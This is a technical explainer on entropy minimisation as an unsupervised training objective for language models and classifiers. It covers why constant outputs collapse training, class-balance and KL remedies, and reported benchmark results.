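# Entropy minimisation in language models: why it collapses and what prevents it

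## Why a constant output minimises entropy

Entropy minimisation is a way to train a model without labelled examples. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when every outcome is equally likely. The method adjusts a model to lower the entropy of its own outputs, which makes it more certain of whatever it already tends to produce. For two decades researchers used it mainly on classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into fixed categories. In 2025 several groups used it as the only training signal for large language models and reported large gains in mathematics and programming. When training continued for longer, some of these runs collapsed, meaning that the model kept becoming more certain while its answers became useless.

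The simplest collapsed model gives the same answer to every question with complete certainty. Its entropy is therefore zero, the lowest possible value of the training objective.

### What a language model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

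pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Software draws a token at random from the model's next-token distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the model produces an end marker, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The probability π(y|x) of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by taking the most probable token each time.

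A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on example conversations and, usually, on human preferences. This further training can change how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the questions where its most common answer has a probability of 70%, that answer is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often its answer was right. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

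Instruction tuning alone is a poor reason to dismiss a model's confidence, because its effect on calibration varies between models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average across six pairs of models, and raised calibration error by 13.1%. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a test on one dataset of short user requests, calibration got worse in five of eight pairs and better in three. Two of those three were Qwen2.5 models, the family used in many of the entropy-minimisation experiments, and their calibration error roughly halved.

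### Three entropies

Token-level entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, added up over a response. For one sampled response of T tokens it is

H_token = Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

and v runs over the vocabulary. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, use this sum. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, divide it by the number of generated tokens.

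Trajectory-level entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. Nobody can list all possible responses, so researchers estimate it from N sampled ones:

H_traj ≈ −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(yⁱ|x)

By the chain rule of probability, the summed token-level entropy and the trajectory-level entropy are equal when averaged over infinitely many samples, but using them as rewards trains the model differently. A reward based on the trajectory-level estimate favours responses that were probable as a whole, while one based on the token-level estimate favours responses where the model had few likely alternatives at each step, regardless of which tokens were sampled.

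Answer-level entropy ignores the wording. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sample G responses to a question, cluster those with the same meaning and take the share of each cluster c as its probability:

p(c|x) ≈ |c|/G and H_answer = −Σ_c p(c|x) log p(c|x)

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem, each with a different derivation. Six end in "7" and two in "9", so the answer-level entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56 nats. If all eight ended in "7", the entropy would be zero, even though the derivations differed.

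### The assumption behind the method

Lowering entropy helps only if the model's confidence tracks correctness. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy and confidence were highly correlated in its training runs. A later survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), splits the assumption into two conditions. The starting model must already give good solutions a useful share of the probability, and its confidence must track correctness on the kind of problem at hand. The second condition can fail. When Agarwal and colleagues tried entropy minimisation on predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, accuracy barely moved (65.9% before, at most 66.3% after).

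If a calibrated model gives one answer probability 0.7 and another 0.3 on each of many questions, the likelier answer is right on 70% of them and the other on the remaining 30%. An answer drawn at random from the model is therefore right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while always giving the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. Sharpening, which means moving probability towards outputs the model already prefers, thus raises accuracy by 12 percentage points without adding any knowledge. It also makes the model completely certain on every question, including the 30% it gets wrong, so its confidence no longer separates good answers from bad.

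Sharpening has more room to help in step-by-step mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step on grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always correct, even though many samples gave a different one. Sharpening such a model therefore brings a large gain with little risk.

### Every deterministic mapping has zero entropy

Entropy cannot be negative, and it is −1 × log 1 = 0 when a model gives one output with probability 1. (Outcomes with probability 0 contribute nothing, by convention.) This holds for each prompt separately and for any output, so every mapping that assigns exactly one output to each prompt minimises all three entropies. A softmax with finite logits can only approach zero entropy, but it can get equally close for any of these mappings.

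Take four questions whose correct answers are 3, 5, 7 and 9, and four models that answer them with a single digit.

| Model | Answers | Mean entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Always "0" | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Right answers, wrong questions | 5, 7, 9, 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Right nine times in ten | 3, 5, 7, 9 with probability 0.9, otherwise "0" | 0.33 | 90% |

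Ten digits and four questions give 10,000 deterministic mappings from questions to digits. All of them get the same score, though only one is entirely correct and ten are constant. The last row is perhaps a bigger problem for the method than this tie, because a model that is right 90% of the time scores below one that is never right.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), who reward agreement among a model's own answers in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, point out that giving an identical response to every input is an optimal policy under that reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that entropy objectives "may permit trivial solutions". This also happens in practice. In one run in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the model was producing the same character for every prompt after a few updates. These objectives don't compare answers across prompts. Marginal entropy,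 the entropy of the answers pooled over all questions, would distinguish the first two rows of the table, and researchers have long used it for that purpose with classifiers.

### What decides which minimum training reaches

Since the objective is indifferent among these mappings, the outcome depends on where training starts and how it moves. The movement follows from the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits. For the softmax, ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Differentiating H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ then gives

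∂H/∂zᵢ = −Σⱼ (ln pⱼ + 1) pⱼ(δᵢⱼ − pᵢ)
= −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ(1 − H)
= −pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H)

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes the same result as pᵢ(sᵢ − H), where sᵢ = −ln pᵢ is the token's surprisal. A gradient descent step of size η therefore changes each logit by +η pᵢ(ln pᵢ + H). A logit rises only if its token's probability is above exp(−H).

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.030 nats and the threshold exp(−1.030) is 0.357, so only the first token's probability is above the threshold.

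| Token | Probability | ln p + H | Change in logit (η = 1) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.337 | +0.168 | 0.561 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.174 | −0.052 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.580 | −0.116 | 0.169 |

After one step the entropy is 0.978, and A starts the next step with a larger lead over B. The formula has no term for correctness, so B's probability falls even if B is the right token. As A's probability nears 1, the gradient shrinks to zero, so nothing in the objective will later correct a mistake.

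Agarwal and colleagues prove a related result: when entropy minimisation can freely change the logits of a single distribution, the most likely token stays the most likely. If this held for real models, each prompt's most likely answer would become its only answer, and the model would converge to "0" only on prompts where "0" was already the most likely answer. Two features of real models prevent it from holding.

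A response has many tokens, so its total entropy depends on what follows each possible opening. Suppose an opening with probability 0.6 leads to varied continuations with an entropy of 2 nats, while another with probability 0.4 leads to a single fixed continuation. The total entropy is 0.67 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.87 nats. Shifting probability to the second opening lowers the total because the varied continuations become less likely. Minimising entropy over the whole response can therefore favour an opening that was less likely under the starting model, only because the text after it is predictable.

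The other is that all prompts share the same parameters. In a simplified case, a single adjustable number is added to the logit of "0" on all four questions, and each question has two candidate answers, "0" and the correct one. On three questions "0" has probability 0.6, and on the fourth 0.4. By the formula above, each of the first three pushes the shared number up by 0.097 and the fourth pushes it down by 0.097, so the number rises overall. This makes "0" more likely on the fourth question too, although the correct answer was ahead there. Once the probability of "0" on that question passes one half, the fourth question also pushes the number up.

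Sharing parameters across inputs can also help. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model separately on each of six problems for which the most confident response was mostly wrong. Two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2024) reported a similar result for image classifiers. When it removed every image that the classifier had initially labelled correctly and minimised entropy on the rest, the classifier still gained 10.5 points on held-out images, compared with 12.4 when it used all the images. So the assumption that confident outputs are correct explains only part of why the method works. An update on one input also changes the outputs for others, and considering each prompt separately can't predict whether they will get better or worse.

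### Rewards, groups and the KL penalty

Token-level entropy is a smooth function of the logits, so a training program can differentiate it directly. Agreement among final answers is not, and for such scores researchers use reinforcement learning. The model samples responses, called rollouts, each rollout receives a reward r(y), and a policy gradient raises the probability of those that did better than expected:

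gradient = E[A(y) ∇ log π(y|x)], with A(y) = r(y) − the average reward for that prompt

A(y) is the advantage ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of outputs). Estimating the average reward used to take a second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which dispenses with it: the program samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and compares them with each other,

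Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token in rollout i receives the advantage Aᵢ. GRPO also clips the update, so that a token's probability gains nothing further from moving beyond a set ratio in one round. RLOO, a close relative, subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts.

In the earlier example, six of eight responses end in "7". Suppose a majority-vote reward gives 1 to the most common answer in the group and 0 to any other. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the six responses each receive an advantage of +0.58 and the other two each receive −1.73. These advantages are the same whether or not 7 is correct. When all eight responses give the same answer, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that prompt. A model that answers "0" to every prompt therefore always receives full reward and zero advantage,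 so training with this reward does not change it.

Most such programs can add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from a fixed copy of the model, the reference model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

with both averages taken over the trained model's own responses. The penalty is meant to prevent the exploitation of a flawed reward and the loss of earlier abilities, and the coefficient β sets its strength. For a fixed reward the best policy has a closed form, which He and colleagues use in their analysis: π*(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(y)/β). Among responses with equal reward, the reference model's preferences survive.

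The KL penalty breaks the tie between the right answers and "0", but how strongly depends on its coefficient, β. If the reference model answers "0" to some question once in a million samples, then a model that always answers "0" has a KL divergence of at least ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 on that question. With the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 0.55, more than half of the largest possible majority-vote reward. Agarwal and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues both set β to 0.001, which reduces the penalty to 0.014, small enough to do little to prevent a constant answer.

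The implementation also matters, because a program cannot sum over all possible responses and must estimate the divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues show that one common estimator has an expected gradient of zero when placed directly in the loss. On average, it therefore does not move the trained model towards the reference model, whatever the value of β.

### Two other things called collapse

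"Model collapse" often refers to what happens when developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Rare words, facts and styles appear less often in each round of generated text, so each new model learns a narrower distribution than the last. This process involves no reward, and fresh human text can counteract this narrowing. Entropy minimisation also trains a model on its own outputs, but it fails because a constant answer is optimal under its objective, even with unlimited samples. He et al. also call this reward-driven failure "model collapse".

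In reinforcement learning with verified rewards, a program checks each answer against the correct one. Entropy tends to fall during this training, even though the objective doesn't reward low entropy. This side effect is usually called "entropy collapse". Luo and colleagues trace it to sampling. In the three-token example, their formula implies that rewarding A lowers the entropy, while rewarding B or C raises it. Since the model draws common tokens most often, most of the rewarded tokens are like A, and the distribution narrows. Rollouts then become more alike, their advantages shrink and progress stalls.

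Entropy also falls in label-free training, and He et al. saw it fall faster under majority-vote rewards than under rewards for correct answers. But if B is the right token, a verified reward raises B's probability whenever the model samples it, while direct entropy minimisation lowers it from the first step. A model that answers "0" to all four questions gets full reward from a majority vote but none from a verifier.

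## Classifiers: how a class-balance term rules out a single label

Classifiers had this problem long before language models did. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a program can count how often the classifier uses each one. If it gives nearly every input the same label, something has probably gone wrong. In 1992 three researchers made that count part of the training objective.

### A few correct labels make a constant answer costly

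Grandvalet and Bengio (2005), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, avoided the worst of the problem by keeping some correct labels. They trained a classifier to maximise

Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ) over the labelled examples − λ Σ H(p(·|xᵢ)) over the unlabelled ones

where λ sets how much the unlabelled examples count. With λ = 1 the formula matches a version of self-training, in which a classifier labels the examples it is confident about and then learns from these pseudo-labels. A constant classifier does very badly here. It is certain about every unlabelled example, but it also gives a probability near zero to the correct label of every labelled example from another class, and the logarithm of a number near zero is hugely negative.

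The method assumes that the classes are well separated. Lowering the entropy of unlabelled points moves the boundary between classes away from them, ideally into a gap between two clusters. Grandvalet and Bengio tested it on artificial data with two classes and 50 input dimensions. Averaged over 75 set-ups, the error was 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same type of classifier trained without the unlabelled data and 10.4% for one trained with every label. They then drew data in which the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster, which made the assumption false. The method still did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because cross-validation chose a λ close to zero, which effectively removed the entropy term. Cross-validation compares settings on held-out labelled examples, so this check is impossible without labels. There is also no likelihood term to penalise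 a classifier that gives every input the same label.

### Mutual information

On wholly unlabelled data, entropy is lowest when no decision boundary passes near any data point. The easiest way to achieve this is to have fewer boundaries, but Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010) point out in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* that this tends to remove whole categories. Their remedy builds on *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, in which Bridle, Heading and MacKay (1992) wanted a classifier to be decisive about each input and also "fair", spreading the inputs evenly over the labels. Either property alone is trivial to achieve, since a classifier can be decisive by always choosing the same label or fair by always giving every label the same probability.

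Both properties follow from a single quantity, the mutual information between the input X and the label Y, which measures how much the input reveals about the label:

I(X;Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y)], where p(y) = Σₓ p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(y) is the share of label y in the predictions pooled over all inputs. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the expression splits into two sums. The one containing log p(y|x) is the average entropy of the individual predictions with its sign reversed, −H(Y|X). In the other, log p(y) does not depend on x, so summing over x turns p(x) p(y|x) into p(y) and leaves −Σ_y p(y) log p(y), which is the marginal entropy H(Y). Therefore

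I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Entropy minimisation uses only the second term. The first is the class-balance term. An example with images from four equally common classes shows its effect.

| Classifier | Marginal entropy (nats) | Mean entropy per image | Mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 100% |
| Always "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Equal probability for all four labels | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 25% |
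| Right groups, names swapped | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0% |

Under entropy alone the constant classifier ties with the perfect one. Under mutual information it scores log 4 = 1.386 nats less.

The balance term also changes individual updates. From the gradient in Gomes and colleagues, the push on the logit of label k for one input is proportional to

pₖ(ln(pₖ/p̄ₖ) − Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/p̄_c))

where p̄ₖ is the average probability of label k over all inputs. Without the p̄ terms this is pₖ(ln pₖ + H), the step that plain entropy minimisation takes. Take again the distribution 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over A, B and C, for which entropy minimisation raised A's logit by 0.168. If the classifier already gives A an average probability of 0.8, and B and C 0.1 each, A's logit now falls by 0.352 and B's rises by 0.260. A is still the likeliest label for this input, but it is less likely here than on the average input,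 and the comparison with the average decides the direction.

A class-balance term does not make the labels correct. Suppose there are eight images, two from each of four classes. A classifier can assign the four labels with complete certainty in 65,536 ways, and 2,520 of these use each label exactly twice. All 2,520 have the maximum mutual information, but only 24 of them group the images correctly, and only one of those also gives each class its correct name. Bridle and colleagues drew 30 points from a single round cloud, which contained no separate classes, and trained a classifier with ten possible labels on them. The classifier still divided the cloud into regions holding roughly equal numbers of points.

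Gomes and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for complicated boundaries, in the simplest case λ times the sum of the squared weights. On a toy dataset with three clusters, they started with 50 labels, and only three were still in use after training. On 1,400 photographs from four categories, the grouping matched the true categories best when the method settled on four clusters. The penalty is thus largely responsible for finding sensible classes, while the balance term keeps them from merging into one.

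### Adapting a trained classifier to new images

A classifier that has already learned its task starts much closer to the right grouping. Its difficulty is a change in the inputs, such as fog, a noisy camera or another hospital's scanner. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, let a trained classifier adapt to such inputs while it is in use, with no labels and no access to the original training data. For each batch of test images, their program does three things:

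1. It recalculates the mean and variance that the network's normalisation layers use to standardise its internal signals.
2. It computes the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies afterwards.

These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 1,000 labels and 15 kinds of artificial damage, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for the first step alone. Tent failed when the classifier started out too weak. A model trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of photographed house numbers before adaptation and 79.8% afterwards.

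Wang and colleagues knew that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, and they relied on sharing parameters across a batch to prevent it. But giving the whole batch one label with full confidence also produces zero entropy, and changing a few scales and shifts is enough to do this. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) mixed images with all 15 kinds of damage, at the highest severity, into one stream. Tent lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 30.6% to 13.4%, and that of a vision transformer from 29.9% to 16.5%. At a milder severity, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%. In a separate run on very noisy images, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a single class. The gradient suddenly grew as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero.

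They blamed the collapse on images with large, noisy gradients. Their method, SAR, has three defences. It skips any image whose entropy is above 0.4 × ln 1000 = 2.76 nats. For the rest, it nudges the parameters in the direction that raises entropy fastest and uses the gradient from there, which favours flat regions, where entropy changes little with the parameters and a bad update does little damage. If the running average of the entropy falls below a small threshold, it restores the original parameters.

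Niu and colleagues added these defences one at a time on the transformer, with the test images sorted by class. Average accuracy was 47.6% with entropy minimisation alone, 53.1% after adding the filter, 54.5% after adding the flat-region step and 58.2% after adding the reset. The gain from the reset came entirely from images damaged by snow, where accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1%, and frost, where it rose from 22.1% to 48.3%. On those images the model had collapsed despite the other two defences. The reset works because extremely low entropy is the clearest sign of collapse, even though it is also the goal of training.

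An earlier method, EATA, resembles the KL penalty in that it penalises changes to weights that mattered for the model's original task. It collapsed less often than Tent but averaged only 49.9% in the same test. All these methods either make a constant label harder to reach or undo the damage once the model is there, but none makes it a worse solution of the objective.

### The balance term in practice

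Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, change the objective. Their method, SHOT, fixes the classifier's last layer and retrains the layers below it on unlabelled images to minimise the mean entropy minus the marginal entropy. This difference is the negative of the mutual information. They also test the balance term directly, on datasets where the new images differ in style from the old ones, for example photographs instead of clip art.

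| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy before | Entropy alone | Entropy and balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 31 | 79.3% | 83.5% | 87.3% |
| Office-Home | 65 | 60.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| VisDA-C | 12 | 46.6% | 63.3% | 80.4% |

On Office-Home, entropy minimisation alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4.7 points compared with no training. With the balance term added, accuracy rose 10.3 points above that same baseline. The balance term does not stop the model from becoming certain of a wrong label, so Liang and colleagues also assigned each image a pseudo-label based on the nearest cluster of images. This brought accuracy to 71.8%, a small gain compared with the balance term's.

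The term assumes that all labels are about equally common, which can be false. In another experiment, the new images covered only 25 of the 65 Office-Home classes. Liang and colleagues dropped the balance term there because it would have pushed images into the 40 empty classes. Minimising entropy alone then raised accuracy from 62.8% to 76.8%. Minimising entropy tends to remove categories, but this probably does less harm when most of them are absent from the data.

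Even with every class present, a class-balance term can score the wrong classifier higher if the classes are unequal in size. If 90% of inputs belong to one of two classes, a perfect classifier has a marginal entropy of 0.325 nats, while one that wrongly splits the inputs in half has 0.693. Gomes and colleagues show how to correct this when the proportions are known. Up to a constant, the marginal entropy is the negative KL divergence between the pooled predictions and a uniform distribution, so one can replace the uniform distribution with the expected proportions. The perfect classifier then has a divergence of zero. However, a classifier that always gives the common label now has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, compared with 0.693 when the classes are equal, so the term does little to prevent this collapse when one label is very common.

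### Predictions that start out skewed

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces collapse to the predictions a model makes before it adapts. A change in the inputs can move the internal representations of two classes so close together that they fall on the same side of a decision boundary. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group, and the model assigns more inputs to the label it already predicts too often. Nielen and colleagues treat the large gradients observed by Niu and colleagues as an effect of collapse, not its cause. They compared how often a ResNet-50 predicted a label before and after entropy minimisation, using tissue images from different hospitals and damaged photographs from ImageNet-C.

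| Test images | Label | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

A model that started with a mild skew towards "Normal" ended up predicting classes in close to their true proportions, while one with a strong skew stopped finding tumours. Four cases are too few to establish where the threshold lies, but they suggest it may help to count the model's predictions before training to see how skewed they are.

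Their remedy, DSBR, divides each input's entropy by K times the current share of its predicted label, where K is the number of labels. With 85% of predictions "Normal" and 15% "Tumour", each "Normal" image gets a weight of 0.59 and each "Tumour" image 3.33, so the two groups contribute equally to the update. Across four medical datasets, DSBR raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 4.2 points for ResNets and 2.6 for vision transformers, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for Tent. On the tissue images, Tent's accuracy fell to chance for many pairs of hospitals, while DSBR's did not for any pair.

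The tissue images contain equal numbers of the two classes, which suits a method that gives every predicted label equal weight. The method helped little on the brain scans, the most unbalanced of the four datasets, where the most common tumour type can outnumber the rarest by 28 to 1. One model gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.7. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the original models, which were trained on few scans. The order of the images also matters. When ImageNet-C images arrived sorted by class, DSBR with its default settings raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to only 42.2%, while plain Tent reached 53.0%. Using a slower running average of the label shares raised DSBR to 56.2%.

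Reweighting also leaves the constant classifier as a perfect solution under DSBR, because weights cannot raise an entropy that is already zero. SHOT's balance term rules out that solution, and this difference matters for long training.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can also act as a classifier, for example by labelling statements true or false. The proportion of true statements is usually unknown, so researchers have replaced the balance term with rules of logic.

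*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Each question appears twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The probe gives the two resulting statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

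[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out assigning 0.5 to both. A probe that labels every statement true has p⁺ = p⁻ = 1 and a loss of 2, and one that labels every statement false has p⁺ = p⁻ = 0 and a loss of 1.

A probe can still give a constant answer by scoring every "Yes" statement as true and every "No" statement as false. Then p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 on every question, so its loss is zero. The method prevents this in a separate step, by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each of them and doing the same for the "No" statements. A linear probe then has the same average score on both sets, so it cannot put every "Yes" above the threshold and every "No" below it. Like a balance term, this subtraction rules out giving every question the same answer, but it does not fix the proportion of each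 answer.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) argues that features other than truth also minimise this loss. For example, a probe that accepts "Yes" for questions that mention a country and "No" for the rest is consistent and certain on every pair, so its loss is zero. The same holds for any other property that only some questions have. Which feature the probe finds depends on how prominent each one is in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the same point about the subtraction step. Subtraction removes the most prominent difference, which is the wording of "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge. This is the same problem as the arbitrary split of Bridle and colleagues, except that the constraint is a logical rule instead of equal class sizes.

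*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which uses the language model's own predictions to choose among such splits. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Identical labels score almost perfectly on this measure, called mutual predictability, because a model that has read 99 examples labelled "True" will predict "True" for the hundredth with near certainty, whatever its content. The method therefore adds logical constraints. For instance, two solutions to a problem that reach different answers can't both be correct, so at least one must be labelled "False".

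The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and it performed comparably to its human-supervised counterpart. This is far stronger evidence than a result on a toy dataset, but a logical rule excludes identical labels only if the data contain statements that conflict. If the statements are unrelated, labelling them all "True" is consistent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses this method together with several others and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. This condition is a more general form of the assumption that confidence tracks correctness.

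### Answers without a fixed list of labels

Most label-free training of language models uses open-ended questions, which provide less information for a balance term. A classifier has one list of labels for all inputs, and the rough frequency of each label may be known, but mathematics problems share no such list. A program can still pool the final answers from a batch and compute their entropy. For 64 problems with 64 different correct answers, a perfect model has a marginal entropy of ln 64 = 4.16 nats, while a model that always answers "0" has a marginal entropy of zero, so the term would penalise the constant answer.

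It would also be easy to satisfy in useless ways. A model that copies the first number in each question is completely certain, and if those numbers all differ, it has the same mutual information as the perfect model. The right target is also unknown. Small whole numbers are common answers in real problem sets, so a correct model falls short of the maximum by an unknown amount, and pushing its mutual information higher would reward unusual answers over right ones. With essays or computer programs, someone would first have to decide which responses to different prompts count as the same.

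Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because GRPO compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a penalty applied equally to the whole group cancels out. The penalty would have to depend on the individual answer, for example by being larger when that answer is common across the batch. This could help while some rollouts still differ, but not once they all answer "0".

No published work appears to have tested a marginal-entropy term on open-ended answers. Some groups have tried rewarding novelty, but that encourages different responses to the same prompt, whereas marginal entropy depends on whether different prompts get different answers.

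## Entropy as the training loss: large gains within a few steps

Agarwal and colleagues and Gao and colleagues made the case for entropy minimisation in language models in two studies. Both groups trained models only to lower their own entropy, without a balance term or any other comparison between prompts, and took their main results from runs of 100 steps or fewer.

### Three ways to lower entropy

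Two of the three methods in Agarwal and colleagues change the model's parameters. In EM-FT (fine-tuning), the model writes a response to each prompt, and the loss is the token-level entropy of that response, differentiated directly. In EM-RL, the reward for a policy gradient is negative entropy, with four rollouts per prompt. EM-RL-token uses the negative sum of the token-level entropies as this reward. EM-RL-sequence uses log π(y|x), the log-probability of the whole response, whose average is the negative trajectory-level entropy.

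All of these aim to lower the same average, but they follow different gradients. Write H(y) for the token-level entropy summed along response y. The model's parameters affect both the entropies along each response and how often the model writes that response, so the gradient has two terms:

∇E[H(y)] = E[∇H(y)] + E[H(y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

EM-FT follows only E[∇H(y)], and EM-RL-token follows only the other term. EM-RL-sequence follows the whole gradient.

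The two methods push in opposite directions in the earlier example, where an opening with probability 0.6 leads to varied continuations with an entropy of 2 nats, and an opening with probability 0.4 leads to a single fixed continuation. EM-FT pushes the logit of the likelier opening up by 0.097, because that opening is already ahead. EM-RL-token pushes it down by 0.48, because responses that begin that way have more entropy later. EM-RL therefore directly rewards a model for choosing tokens that lead to predictable text, while EM-FT does not. EM-RL also tends to favour shorter responses, because its rewards are sums over tokens.

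EM-INF (INF stands for inference) leaves the parameters alone. Before drawing each token, the program treats the logits z as free numbers and takes 5 to 15 gradient steps to reduce

max(H(softmax(z)), δ)

The constant δ is an entropy floor, which worked best between 0.1 and 0.5. Once the entropy falls below δ, the loss is constant and the adjustment stops. Without the floor, the method would approach greedy decoding. The adjustment never changes which token is most likely. Each new token starts from the original model's logits, so adjustments cannot accumulate over many prompts as they can in training.

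### Results with and without labels

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a further-trained version of the same model, on 25,000 programming prompts. All the prompts came from existing datasets. Other runs used the same prompts with labels (correct answers or test cases for programs). The five mathematics tests averaged here include MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

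| Training | Labels | MATH500 | Five mathematics tests | Two programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.8 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 48.2 | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 71.8 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 73.0 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | No | 67.2 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 67.2 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 70.8 | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token gained 18.0 points in mathematics, compared with 19.0 for RLOO with correct answers, and 4.7 points in programming, compared with 5.2. EM-FT came close in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but it barely helped in programming, where the score on one of the two tests fell from 18.4 to 17.2.

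Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained much less. The three kinds of entropy training raised its average on the five mathematics tests from 19.6 to between 19.9 and 20.5. RLOO raised it to 25.6, so the model could learn from these prompts when training used the correct answers. On Minerva, a test of undergraduate science problems, all three kinds of entropy training lowered its score from 22.4 to 19.1 or less. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen2.5 starts with, which makes its confidence a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

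Changing how Llama's tokens were chosen helped more than training the model. The decoding method EM-INF raised the average to 21.7. A simpler method reached 23.1 by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, until each distribution's entropy had fallen by roughly half. Greedy decoding left the average at 19.6. Some of these tests have fewer than 100 problems, so the ranking of the decoding methods is uncertain.

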